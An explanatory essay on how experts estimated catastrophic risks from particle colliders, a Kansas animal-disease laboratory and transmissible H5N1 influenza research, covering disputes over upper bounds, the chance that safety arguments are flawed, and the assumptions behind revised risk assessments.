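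Congress has barred the FAA until 2028 from regulating the safety of passengers on private spacecraft, except in response to serious accidents or dangerous incidents. A company that sells a seat must describe the known hazards in writing, disclose the safety record of similar vehicles and warn the passenger that the government has not certified the spacecraft as safe, but it does not have to estimate the passenger's chance of dying.

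## Particle colliders and the chance that the argument is wrong

Particle colliders smash particles together at nearly the speed of light so that physicists can study what comes out. Some people feared that an experiment at one of two colliders might destroy the Earth, a danger that nobody could opt out of, unlike the danger of flying on a private spacecraft. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, began colliding gold nuclei in 2000. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the European laboratory CERN near Geneva, started up in 2008. Physicists who defended these machines published risk figures as low as 2 in 10^36, and their critics asked how far anyone can trust such low figures.

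### Strangelets, black holes and vacuum decay

*The Black Hole Case* (2009), by the legal scholar Eric Johnson, describes how the RHIC scare began. In 1999, Walter Wagner wrote to *Scientific American* about the possibility that RHIC would create black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but added that the collisions might produce "strangelets". The press took up the story, although Wilczek had called a strangelet disaster "not plausible".

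Ordinary nuclei are made of two kinds of quark, up and down. Strange matter would also contain a third, heavier kind, the strange quark. A strangelet is a small lump of strange matter. Nobody has found one, but some theorists think strange matter could be more stable than ordinary matter. A strangelet with a negative electric charge would attract the positively charged nuclei around it, absorb them and grow. According to *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999), it might eventually turn the whole Earth into a ball about 100 metres in radius.

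The black hole Wagner worried about would be microscopic at first, but it might sink into the Earth and swallow the planet. The third fear was vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its most stable state, much as very pure water can stay liquid below its freezing point until something disturbs it. A violent enough collision might tip a tiny region into the stable state, and the change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

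### The theoretical case for RHIC

Before RHIC started, Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review these dangers. In their report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues dealt quickly with black holes. They calculated the strength of gravity in a collision on a scale where a black hole forms at 1. Even assuming that all the energy was squeezed into the smallest possible space, they got 10^-22.

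They spent most of their effort on strangelets. A disaster would require four things to be true, and they had a reason to doubt each one:

- Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk. Astronomers and physicists had looked hard for it and found none.
- Very small lumps would have to last long enough to do harm. Small lumps have a lot of surface for their size, which should make them unstable.
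- The most stable lumps would have to be negatively charged. Equal numbers of the three quarks would have no overall charge, but the strange quark is negative and heavy, so there should be slightly too few of them and the lump should be positive. A positive strangelet would surround itself with electrons and stay harmless.
- A collision would have to produce one. Strangelets are cold and fragile compared with the fireball in a collision, so making one would be like making an ice cube in a furnace.

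The reviewers estimated how likely the last condition was using data from an older Brookhaven accelerator. In those collisions, each extra proton or neutron in a clump made it about 50 times rarer, and the reviewers assumed that each strange quark would make it another 5 times rarer. A dangerous strangelet might contain the equivalent of 20 protons and neutrons, with 22 strange quarks. Clumps of two are common, so the reviewers counted 18 factors of 50 for the additional particles and 22 factors of 5 for the strange quarks, which gives about one such strangelet in 10^46 collisions. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10^11 collisions in ten years, so its chance of making one would be about 2 in 10^35.

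This is a strong argument, but its four reasons are less independent than they look. Physicists trust the basic theory of quarks, but they could not use it to calculate the properties of strange matter reliably. They relied on rough models instead, and a mistake in those models could undermine several of the reasons at once.

### From natural collisions to an upper bound

The reviewers also wanted evidence that depended less on theory. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been colliding with each other and with other matter for billions of years. If N natural collisions have happened without a disaster, the chance of disaster per collision is probably not much more than 1 in N. If it were 1 in N, the chance of seeing no disaster in N collisions would be 37%, and if it were 3 in N, only 5%. Multiplying the chance per collision by the number of collisions planned gives an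 upper bound on the chance that the collider causes a disaster.

Jaffe and colleagues estimated that about 10^47 comparable collisions between iron nuclei have taken place in the part of the universe that could have affected us by now. Dividing RHIC's 2 × 10^11 collisions by 10^47 gives a bound of 2 in 10^36 on the chance that RHIC would trigger vacuum decay. The bound is weaker for nuclei as heavy as gold, at 2 in 10^26, because they are much rarer in cosmic rays.

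Strangelets are harder to rule out using cosmic rays, because a cosmic ray usually hits something that is standing still, and the debris keeps moving forward at close to the speed of light. A strangelet is probably about as fragile as a nucleus, so at that speed it would break up when it ran into other nuclei. RHIC's two beams have equal energy and meet head-on, so their motions cancel out and a strangelet could emerge almost at rest. It could then stop intact in the surrounding concrete or metal and begin to absorb nuclei. The Moon, which has no atmosphere to protect it, could therefore have survived billions of years of collisions that would be dangerous in a laboratory.

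Jaffe and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that only one lunar strangelet in a million would survive, compared with those at RHIC. The bound they got depended on how closely they required the natural collisions to resemble RHIC's:

| Collisions counted on the Moon | Upper bound on the chance of disaster over ten years at RHIC |
|---|---|
| Iron hitting iron, at the older accelerator's energy | 2 in 100 billion |
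| Gold or similar nuclei hitting iron, at the older accelerator's energy | 2 in 1 million |
| Iron hitting iron, at RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 |
| Gold or similar nuclei hitting iron, at RHIC's energy | No useful bound |

They preferred the top row because theory suggested that lower-energy collisions were more likely to produce strangelets and that iron was nearly as effective as gold at producing them. That may well be right, but the choice relies on theory, which the cosmic-ray evidence was supposed to make unnecessary.

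Dar and colleagues, who all worked at CERN, avoided the problem of speed by counting only the rare cases in which two cosmic rays of almost equal energy meet head-on in space, as the beams do at RHIC. Slow strangelets from these collisions would drift in the gas between the stars until a new star formed from it. If p is the chance that a single collision makes a slow strangelet, a star like the Sun would have collected about 10^16 × p of them. Each star that collected one would eventually explode. If these explosions were spread over 10 billion years, a typical galaxy of about 25 billion stars would have about 2.5 × 10^16 × p of them per year. Astronomers see at most about five exploding stars per galaxy per thousand years, and Dar and colleagues assumed that astronomers would have noticed a completely new type that was half as common. On that assumption, p is below 10^-19. With 2 × 10^10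 collisions a year, the chance of disaster at RHIC would be below 2 in 1 billion per year, or 2 in 100 million over ten years.

This bound also has a gap. A strangelet that lasted longer than a ten-millionth of a second could come to rest at RHIC and begin to grow, but in space it would decay long before it reached a star. The Moon would still provide evidence against such a particle, unless strangelets also emerged only at rest relative to the collision. Jaffe and colleagues found this combination of assumptions contrived, but they admitted it left "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit". They also noted that finding a gap in a bound does not make a disaster more likely.

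### Kent's criticism of the bounds

Dar and colleagues wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But if the risk were as high as their upper bound of 2 in 1 billion per year, running it for that long would have about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. Kent pointed out this mistake. He also multiplied their ten-year bound by the world's population to get 120 expected deaths.

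The first version of the Brookhaven review made a similar claim, describing bounds as weak as 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". In a note added in 2015, Kent suggested how this might have happened. If RHIC were almost certain to destroy the Earth, the Moon would have had essentially no chance of lasting this long, so its survival sounds very reassuring. But if RHIC had a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth, the Moon would have had about a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival is only weak evidence against a risk of that size.

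After Kent complained, the reviewers removed the reassuring phrases and improved their calculations, which produced the bounds in the table. They now said they would not try to decide what level of risk was acceptable. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, observed that they had changed their position considerably. He understood that the American government had approved the experiments based partly on the first version, and he knew of no attempt to get approval again. In April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the first version.

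Kent also tried to work out an acceptable bound. British policy on nuclear waste limited the risk of an accident that would typically kill about five people to 1 in 1,000,000 per year. Applying the same standard to the deaths of 6 billion people gives a limit of about 1 in 10^15 per year. The bound that Dar and colleagues published was about 2 million times higher. If future generations also count, the limit falls to about 1 in 10^22.

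Some people at CERN and Brookhaven had considered a much looser standard, the "asteroid test", which would accept any artificial risk of extinction smaller than the risk from asteroids, about 1 in 1 billion per year. Kent replied that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that far more people die of natural causes. He thought the physicists could have tightened their bounds with more theoretical work, and perhaps with some cautious experiments before using the collider at full power.

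He criticized the bounds but not the theoretical case. The argument that RHIC was safe therefore depended on how much confidence the theory deserved, which neither group of physicists had tried to measure.

### Why survival is weak evidence

The bound for vacuum decay had a deeper problem because it relied on the fact that we are still here, and nobody could have observed anything else. Suppose a million people each play a game that kills 99 players out of 100. The 10,000 survivors might all conclude that the game is safe because it did not harm them. Similarly, if vacuum decay destroyed most regions of the universe, everyone able to think about it would still live in a region that had escaped. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) wrote in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that our survival does not even seem to rule out a disaster every 10,000 years in a typical neighbourhood of the universe.

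We can get around this by looking at objects whose destruction would not have killed us. The other planets in the solar system have not turned into black holes or strange matter in 4.6 billion years, and many stars are more than 10 billion years old. This works for strangelets and black holes, but not for vacuum decay, because the bubble travels at the speed of light and we could not detect it before it reached us.

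Tegmark and Bostrom used the date the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, to estimate the risk of vacuum decay. If vacuum decay were common, few regions of space would have survived that long, and most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier. Using estimates of how many habitable planets formed at each time, they concluded with 99.9% confidence that such disasters strike a given place less than once in about a billion years. The Brookhaven review suggested that natural collisions would trigger a disaster at least 1,000 times as often as a collider would, so they divided by 1,000 to get an upper bound of 1 in 10^12 per year for colliders.

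Kent disagreed again in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*. He argued that we can't learn anything from a planet's formation date about disasters that can only happen to existing planets, because early and late planets would have the same chance of surviving their first 4.6 billion years. This objection seems right for strangelets and black holes. It is much weaker for vacuum decay, which could destroy a region before any planet formed there, and the longer version of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper relied on the date mainly for that case. Kent's other objection, which applies to all three dangers, was that on the most cautious assumptions in the Brookhaven review, natural disasters would be only 10 times as frequent as artificial ones, so the bound would be 1 in 10^10.

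### The Large Hadron Collider

The LHC reaches much higher energies than RHIC, which weakened some of the older arguments. Dar and colleagues had calculated that their bound would be about 53,000 times weaker for CERN's planned collisions between lead nuclei, because cosmic rays with that much energy are so rare. The bound would then be roughly 1 in 10,000 per year, and they recommended finding better evidence.

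The possibility that a collider could make a black hole had also become harder to dismiss. Wilczek had assumed in 1999 that gravity was far too weak for any existing or planned machine to make one. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that advances in string theory later undermined his assumptions. If space has extra dimensions too small to see, gravity could become strong at very short distances, and the LHC might produce microscopic black holes.

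CERN had published a safety report in 2003 and commissioned a new one as the LHC neared completion. Four of the new report's five authors worked in CERN's theory division. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) began with cosmic rays. Since the Earth formed, more than 3 × 10^22 cosmic rays with at least the LHC's collision energy have hit it, equivalent to running the LHC's entire experimental programme about 100,000 times. For the Sun, the equivalent is about a billion times. But the problem of speed applies here too, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray could fly straight through the Earth, while one made at the LHC might be slow enough to stay.

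The detailed answer came from a separate paper by Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*. Mangano was also one of the authors of CERN's review. They gave several reasons why black holes could not be dangerous, each meant to hold even if the previous ones failed:

1. A microscopic black hole should decay almost instantly. Stephen Hawking predicted in the 1970s that black holes give off radiation and shrink, and quantum theory also implies that anything particles can create in a collision can turn back into particles. Nobody had observed Hawking radiation directly, however.
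2. If black holes do not decay, most of them should carry an electric charge, because they form from charged quarks. Charged objects slow down as they pass through matter, so the Earth or the Sun would have stopped many of those made by cosmic rays, and both are still here.
3. If black holes are somehow both stable and neutral, those that could grow quickly inside the Earth would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can see.

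The last of these took up most of the paper. How fast a black hole grows depends on the distance at which gravity changes from unusually strong to its ordinary strength. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole inside the Earth would take longer to become dangerous than the Sun will last. If it is greater, the Earth could be in danger sooner. But cosmic rays would then also have made black holes in white dwarfs, the dense remains of burnt-out stars. A white dwarf can stop even a fast, neutral black hole, which would then consume it. Astronomers have found white dwarfs more than a billion years old, which rules out any distance above about 1.5 nanometres. Between 1.5 and 20 nanometres, both arguments apply.

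Giddings and Mangano assumed that a black hole would grow as fast as possible inside the Earth and as slowly as possible inside a star. In one scenario with seven dimensions of space and time, a black hole would need at least 6 billion years to grow to a dangerous size in the Earth, but at most about 80 million years to consume a heavy white dwarf. Neutron stars, which are denser, provided further evidence. They concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever", but did not give a probability.

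This case is stronger than the one for RHIC because a single mistake would be less likely to invalidate every part of it. Observer selection also affects it less, since the destruction of a distant white dwarf would not have stopped anyone from existing. To assess the risk from strangelets, CERN's reviewers could use eight years of results from RHIC. The particles produced there matched those expected from matter at 1.6 trillion degrees. Collisions at the LHC would be at least as hot, with protons and neutrons spread more thinly, so strangelets should be even less likely to form there.

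At least one physicist still disagreed. In *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes produced at particle colliders*, Plaga (2008) described black holes that existing observations of stars would not have revealed and that would emit dangerous amounts of radiation as they absorbed matter. Giddings and Mangano replied in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes* (2008). Plaga said they reached a different conclusion only because they started from different assumptions about microscopic black holes, and he did not claim that their calculations were wrong.

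### The chance that an argument fails

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano once mentioned probabilities of catastrophe below 10^-40 at a conference in Oxford. Anyone that confident of safety would also have to be that confident that their argument contained no mistake, and no one has a record of reasoning good enough to justify that.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this thought into a formula. They let X stand for the catastrophe and A for the statement that the safety argument is sound. A report that gives a probability of catastrophe is really giving P(X|A), the probability of X if A is true. The probability that matters for a decision is P(X), which also has to cover the case in which the argument fails:

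P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report's argument implies that a catastrophe is practically impossible, so P(X|A) is close to zero. Suppose also that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and that the chance of catastrophe if it does is 1 in 1,000. The first part of the sum is then close to zero, and the second is 0.001 × 0.001, or 1 in 1,000,000. The total is almost the same whether the report's own figure is 1 in 1 billion or 1 in 10^40, so the smaller figure adds very little assurance of safety.

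Allowing for the chance that the argument is wrong matters only when the estimated risk is very low. It hardly changes an estimate of 10%. A flaw could also mean that the risk is lower than estimated, but a risk already close to zero can't fall much further.

### How often scientific arguments fail

Ord and colleagues looked for evidence of how often scientists make serious mistakes. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 of the papers in a large medical database. An analysis they cited estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Retractions cover only the serious flaws that somebody notices, so the true rate could be higher. Hospital staff, whose mistakes can kill patients, got the dose wrong in about 1% to 2% of cases. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about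 11% of the statistical results.

None of these figures applies directly to collider physics. Most of the errors in the journals came from rounding or copying and might not have changed a conclusion, and physicists may be more careful than the average author in a medical database. Still, the figures make 1 in 1,000 look like a reasonable, perhaps optimistic, starting estimate of the chance that an argument is wrong.

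An argument can go wrong in three places:

- **Theory.** In the 19th century Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old. He did not know about radioactivity, which keeps the Earth warm, and the true age is about 4.5 billion years.
- **Model.** The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb understood nuclear physics but left an important reaction out of their model.
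- **Calculation.** NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

The argument of Dar and colleagues had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the risk they calculated. Ord and colleagues also had a real example of a flaw that went unnoticed. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out the problem of observer selection only after RHIC had been running for five years.

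Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg used their formula to work out what would make the LHC's risk acceptable. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and a disaster would kill all 6.5 billion people, the chance that the safety argument was flawed and there was a disaster would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only 1 in 10,000 safety arguments of this quality had a serious flaw, the chance of disaster if the argument was flawed would have to be below 0.15%. They praised Giddings and Mangano for giving several arguments in sequence, but thought that CERN needed a better reason to be confident that the chance was that low.

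### Is the last term guesswork?

The obvious reply is that nobody knows P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admitted that "we really have very little idea" what it is. The result depends heavily on it. The table below assumes a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument fails and a population of 8 billion:

| Chance of disaster if the argument fails | Overall chance of disaster | Expected deaths |
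|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 8,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion | 8 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 trillion | 0.008 |

A defender of colliders can make a good case for one of the lower rows. A flawed proof that colliders are safe does not make them dangerous. Physicists have found several faults in the collider arguments, including the neglect of observer selection and Wilczek's assumption about gravity, and none revealed a real path to disaster. But a handful of harmless mistakes is too little evidence to tell a 1 in 1,000 chance from a 1 in 1,000,000 chance, so the defender has to rely on a general sense of how the world works.

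*Probing the Improbable* also covers the possibility that its own argument is wrong. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the argument is wrong and people should take a report's risk estimate of 1 in 1 billion at face value. The remaining 10% chance that the risk is 1 in 1 million still raises the overall estimate to about 1 in 10 million, 100 times the report's figure.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares warnings about AI with those that NASA ignored before the Challenger accident, defends the use of such rough numbers more generally. Risk managers often have only imprecise and disputed probabilities from experts, and they have to use them when they cannot avoid a choice, since doing nothing is also a choice. This is a fair defence of making an estimate, but it helps little when the plausible values differ by a factor of a million. The formula is then more useful for showing what a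 safety argument still has to establish than for calculating the risk.

Critics also worry that this reasoning would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues replied that there is no known way it could, and that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two risks cancel out. A collider is different because physicists had described specific ways it might do harm, even if they thought them extremely unlikely.

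The chance of a flaw is easier to reduce than to measure. Ord and colleagues recommended that other people repeat the calculations and that physicists look for separate arguments based on different theories. Such arguments help most when no single mistake could invalidate them all. A method that also predicts smaller and more common accidents is easier to test against experience. Ord and colleagues also supported the physicist Francesco Calogero's proposal for two teams, one that tries to assess the risk objectively and one that tries to show that the experiment is dangerous. The teams would criticise each other's work over several rounds. A team trying to show danger might have found the problem of observer selection before RHIC started.

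### The lawsuits

In 2008, Wagner and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer, filed a suit in Hawaii against CERN and several American agencies over the LHC. Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case that September because American courts had no jurisdiction over the collider, according to Scientific American's *Judge scraps lawsuit over Large Hadron Collider*. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in August 2010. It found that Wagner had failed to show a "credible threat of harm" and that the American government did not control the LHC, according to Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010).

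Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a woman's case in early 2010. *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) reports that the court said she could not give "a coherent account of how her fears would come about". Requiring such an account puts the burden of proof on the person who might be harmed, who will rarely know as much physics as the laboratory. A higher administrative court in Münster did consider whether the collider was safe, and decided that a hazard was impossible according to the state of science. Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says* reports that the evidence the court cited was CERN's own safety reports of 2003 and 2008.

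## Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens

The US Congress required a risk assessment for a planned animal-disease laboratory in Kansas, whereas no law required CERN to estimate the risk of its collider. Congress also ordered an independent review of the assessment and withheld the construction money in the meantime. The builder eventually produced two assessments, whose results differed by a factor of more than 600, and the reviewers trusted neither.

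### The Kansas laboratory

The Department of Homeland Security planned the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility, in Manhattan, Kansas, to replace an ageing laboratory on Plum Island, off Long Island. Researchers there would study foot-and-mouth disease, which rarely infects people but spreads very quickly among cattle, pigs and sheep. The United States has been free of the disease since 1929, and since 1937 live virus has not been allowed on the mainland without special permission. About 10% of the country's cattle live within 200 miles of Manhattan.

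The department chose the site in January 2009, after its environmental and security studies found very little difference between the six candidates, according to GAO's *Biological Research*, a review by Congress's auditors. The auditors doubted the evidence that work on the virus would be as safe on the mainland as on an island. The National Research Council's *Introduction* (2012) to its second review describes the two laws that followed. Both blocked construction money until the department had submitted a risk assessment for the Kansas site, and both called for an independent evaluation of that assessment. Neither set a risk threshold that the assessment had to meet.

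For the 2010 assessment, the department's contractors considered accidents in which the virus escaped through the air, in liquid or solid waste, or on people and objects. They estimated how much virus each accident might release and whether it would infect an animal. They used a weather model to track the airborne virus, and other models to simulate how the disease would spread between herds and what it would cost.

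The reviewers saw the work plan before the contractors finished the assessment. The National Research Council's *Preliminary Letter Report* (2010) warned that the plan paid too little attention to wastewater, solid waste and contaminated objects. The department accepted most of the reviewers' advice, and the finished assessment found that the virus was most likely to escape through contaminated objects and people.

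### How the committee arrived at 70%

The US Department of Homeland Security concluded that its planned laboratory in Kansas would add "extremely low risk" of foot-and-mouth disease compared with the chance of the disease arriving from elsewhere. *Evaluation of a Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (National Research Council, 2010) rejected that comparison because the department had never estimated that chance. The department had also assessed accident scenarios separately, without calculating the total risk over the laboratory's planned 50-year life. Using the department's own figures, the review committee calculated a nearly 70% chance that a release would infect animals outside the laboratory during that time, costing $9 billion to $50 billion.

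A 70% chance over 50 years works out to about 2.4% per year, or 1 in 42. The chance for any one scenario in one year would be much smaller, so it is easy to see how the department could call the risk low.

The 70% figure followed from the department's inputs, many of which the committee doubted, though news reports often described it as the National Academy of Sciences' own estimate. The committee thought the true risk could well be higher. The contractors had ignored the daily washing of the animal pens, which would throw far more virus into the air than they had assumed. *Consideration of Site-Specific Risk and Mitigation Factors*, a chapter of the same review, lists risks specific to the site that they had also left out: a veterinary college that treated sick animals would be next door, and a football stadium with 52,200 seats was close by. The cost estimate depended on culling 120 to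 720 herds a day, which the committee did not believe anyone could do.

Government Executive's *Panel* (2010) reported that the committee's chairman, Ronald Atlas, nevertheless called the assessment "an excellent first step". Congress told the department to redo the assessment.

### The revised estimate of 0.11%

The 2012 assessment used probabilistic risk assessment, the method developed for reactors. According to the National Research Council's *Evaluation of Accident Event Modeling* (2012), the contractors listed 142 events that could release the virus and drew event trees for them, with branches for safeguards such as filters, showers and respirators. They also estimated how much virus would get past each safeguard when it worked and when it failed, so each path gave an amount of virus as well as a probability.

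The estimated chance of an accidental release from the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility (NBAF) over 50 years was 0.11%, or about 1 in 46,000 per year. Most of that risk came from earthquakes and tornadoes. A Kansas State University official told KCUR, in *Latest NBAF Report Cuts Risk Of Pathogen Release* (2012), that the risk without them was 0.008%. That is roughly 1 in 600,000 per year for all other causes, including spills, torn gloves, broken filters and careless workers.

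| | 2010 assessment | 2012 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Chance over 50 years | Nearly 70% | 0.11% |
| Equivalent chance per year | About 1 in 42 | About 1 in 46,000 |
| What it measures | A release that infects animals outside | Any accidental release |
| Main cause | Human error | Earthquakes and tornadoes |

The gap is wider than it looks, because not every release infects an animal. Some of the reduction may have been real, since the design was 65% complete by 2012 and a second committee thought the plans looked sound. But that committee attributed much of the reduction to "questionable and inappropriate assumptions" (*Overall Assessment, Findings, and Conclusions*, National Research Council, 2012).

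### The assumptions that moved the number

Human error was the biggest problem. The 2010 assessment had named it the most likely cause of a release, and the first committee agreed. In 2012, the contractors used very low error rates that did not seem to come from published studies or experience. In at least one pathway, they assumed workers in Kansas would make mistakes several times less often than similarly skilled people in similar laboratories. They also left out some ways a mistake could release the virus.

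Assumptions about respirators can greatly change the estimated risk. A worker can breathe in the virus and carry it out of the laboratory in the nose or throat. In the 2010 assessment, workers without respirators accounted for about half of the 70% risk. The 2012 assessment assumed that everyone working with infected animals would always wear a respirator, and that only 2.5% of respirators would fail. For the failure rate, the contractors cited a study of people in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina, but the committee pointed out that about 75% of the respirators in that study had failed. Trained laboratory staff should have fewer failures than people cleaning up after a hurricane, but the contractors still needed evidence that the staff's failure rate would be 30 times lower.

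The committee also objected that laboratories elsewhere generally did not use respirators for this virus. Experiments with a couple of strains had found that showering and changing clothes were enough to stop workers from carrying the infection between animal rooms. If that holds for other strains, the scenario behind half the risk in the 2010 estimate was much too pessimistic. Removing it would have lowered the 50-year figure from 70% to about 45%.

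Other assumptions also lowered the 2012 estimate. For some accidents, the contractors assumed virus concentrations at least 100 times too low. They treated a safeguard as either fully working or broken, though a filter can also work badly without setting off an alarm. They also treated all events as independent, which ignores failures that share a cause. For example, an exhausted worker might fit a respirator badly and then cut short the shower meant to make up for it.

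These errors multiply, so if an analyst is too optimistic by a factor of ten at each of four points along a path, the final estimate is too low by a factor of 10,000, even though each assumption may look only slightly generous.

The contractors also averaged their results in an unusual way. They calculated a low, a middle and a high case, then took a weighted average with weights of 5%, 90% and 5%. This can understate the effect of rare but very large releases. Suppose the middle case is 1 unit of virus and the high case, which only 5% of releases exceed, is 100 units. The contractors' method gives an average of about 6. The true average would be about 50 if the releases followed a lognormal distribution, which is commonly used for quantities that are occasionally very large.

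The committee thought the contractors had overestimated the danger from earthquakes and tornadoes. The contractors had chosen a type of ground shaking that matters more for tall buildings, which raised the estimated frequency of dangerous earthquakes by a factor of perhaps 20. They had also underestimated the building's strength. Correcting only these mistakes would have brought the total below 0.11%. But if ordinary accidents were 1,000 times as likely as the contractors estimated, they alone would bring the total to about 8%.

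The committee concluded that the assessment was "technically inadequate in critical respects". It gave no estimate of its own, and it stressed that flaws in the assessment did not mean the building itself was flawed. KCUR (2012) described NBAF's real risk as still unknown.

A past escape gives some reason to doubt the lower estimate of 1 in 46,000 per year. In 2007 the virus escaped from a laboratory site at Pirbright in England, probably through leaking drains, and infected nearby farms. If laboratories working on the disease had operated for a combined 1,000 years at that level of risk, the chance of even one escape would be about 2%. The Kansas building may be safer than Pirbright was, but the department needs to show why.

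The failed review did not stop the project, because Congress had required only an assessment and a review, and it had received both. Construction of the main laboratory began in 2015, and the Department of Agriculture, which had taken it over, opened it in 2023. A few years without an outbreak will not settle the argument about the risk, because a laboratory with a 2.4% risk each year would still have an 89% chance of avoiding one in its first five years of work on the virus.

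### The dispute over transmissible influenza

An escape from the Kansas laboratory would mostly harm farmers and their animals, but an influenza virus that spreads easily between people could kill millions. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, announced that they had made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it hardly ever passed from one person to another. The researchers wanted to learn which changes might let it start a pandemic, while critics feared that a laboratory accident could release the modified viruses and cause one.

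Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Tom Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, estimated that risk in the journal *mBio* in 2014. They multiplied two probabilities:

1. **A worker becomes infected.** American high-security laboratories working with regulated pathogens had recorded four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 1 in 500 per laboratory-year.
2. **The infection spreads widely.** Models of epidemics put this at between 5% and 60% for an easily transmissible influenza virus.

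Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated a 0.01% to 0.1% chance that a laboratory doing this work would start a pandemic in a given year. Past influenza pandemics had infected roughly 25% to 40% of the world's population. They assumed that between 1% and 60% of those infected would die, and calculated an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths for each year that one laboratory did this work.

Fouchier objected in the same journal in 2015 that Lipsitch and Inglesby had used averaged records from other laboratories, in which none of the infections involved a virus, and had ignored the extra precautions in his own. His staff were vaccinated, wore respirators, had antiviral drugs available and would go into isolation after an accident. He calculated that an infected worker would pass the virus to someone else less than once in 33 billion years.

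| Step | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worker becomes infected | 1 in 500 per laboratory-year | About 1 in 1 million per year, implied by his other figures | About 2,000 times |
| The infection spreads | 5% to 60% | At most 3 in 100,000 | At least 1,700 times |
| Both happen | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 per laboratory-year | 1 in 33 billion per year | At least 3 million times |

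Fouchier counts infection of one other person as spread, while Lipsitch and Inglesby count only an epidemic that escapes control. Such an epidemic is less likely than a single infection, so they disagree by more than the table suggests.

Fouchier was right that the four infections came from bacteria and fungi. But seeing no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is decent evidence only that the rate is below about 1 in 700 per laboratory-year, close to the figure he was disputing. The evidence is even weaker because many of those laboratories did not work with viruses.

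Nearly all of the remaining gap comes from how much Fouchier assumed safeguards would reduce the risk. They had to reduce it by a factor of about 66 million, from 1 infection in 500 years to 1 onward infection in 33 billion years. Eight safeguards that each stopped 90% of the danger would be enough, provided that they failed independently. But a worker who doesn't notice an exposure will not report it, take the drugs or go into isolation, so one oversight can defeat several safeguards.

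*Event tree details and probabilities* (2024), a set of inputs for modelling laboratory accidents, accounts for the limits of protective equipment. A powered respirator reduces what a worker breathes in but does not prevent contamination of the hands. If a glove does not tear, the estimated risk is not reduced at that step, because the worker can still pick up the same material when taking the glove off.

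Viruses have escaped from high-security laboratories. In 2004 a researcher infected with SARS at a virology institute in Beijing passed it to her mother, who died, and to a nurse, who infected others. The institute's precautions were much weaker than Fouchier's, so the outbreak does not refute his estimate for Rotterdam, but it makes that estimate hard to apply to the field as a whole.

As with the colliders, the chance that the argument is wrong matters far more than the low estimate it produces. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance that the true risk is 1 in 10,000 per year, the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, that alone would contribute 1 in 10 million per year, over 3,000 times Fouchier's estimate.

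Lipsitch and Inglesby's calculation has weaknesses too. They averaged the infection rate across laboratories with very different precautions, and a virus that adapts to spread between people might become less deadly. The upper end of their range, 1.4 million deaths a year, assumes both a high chance of spread and a 60% death rate. Klotz (2019), who opposed the experiments, estimated that one laboratory would cause an expected 8,700 deaths a year if the virus were as deadly as the 1918 influenza, but 109 if it resembled seasonal influenza.

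Even so, their estimate of the chance of infection is more believable than Fouchier's, because it is based on recorded accidents. Even if his precautions made an infection 100 times less likely and did nothing else, the chance of a pandemic would be between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 100,000 per laboratory-year. If the pandemic killed 20 million people, the expected harm would be 20 to 200 deaths per laboratory-year.

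### What Gryphon could measure

In October 2014, the American government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) then hired Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, to assess the risks and benefits. Gryphon's final report, published in 2016, was more than 1,000 pages long.

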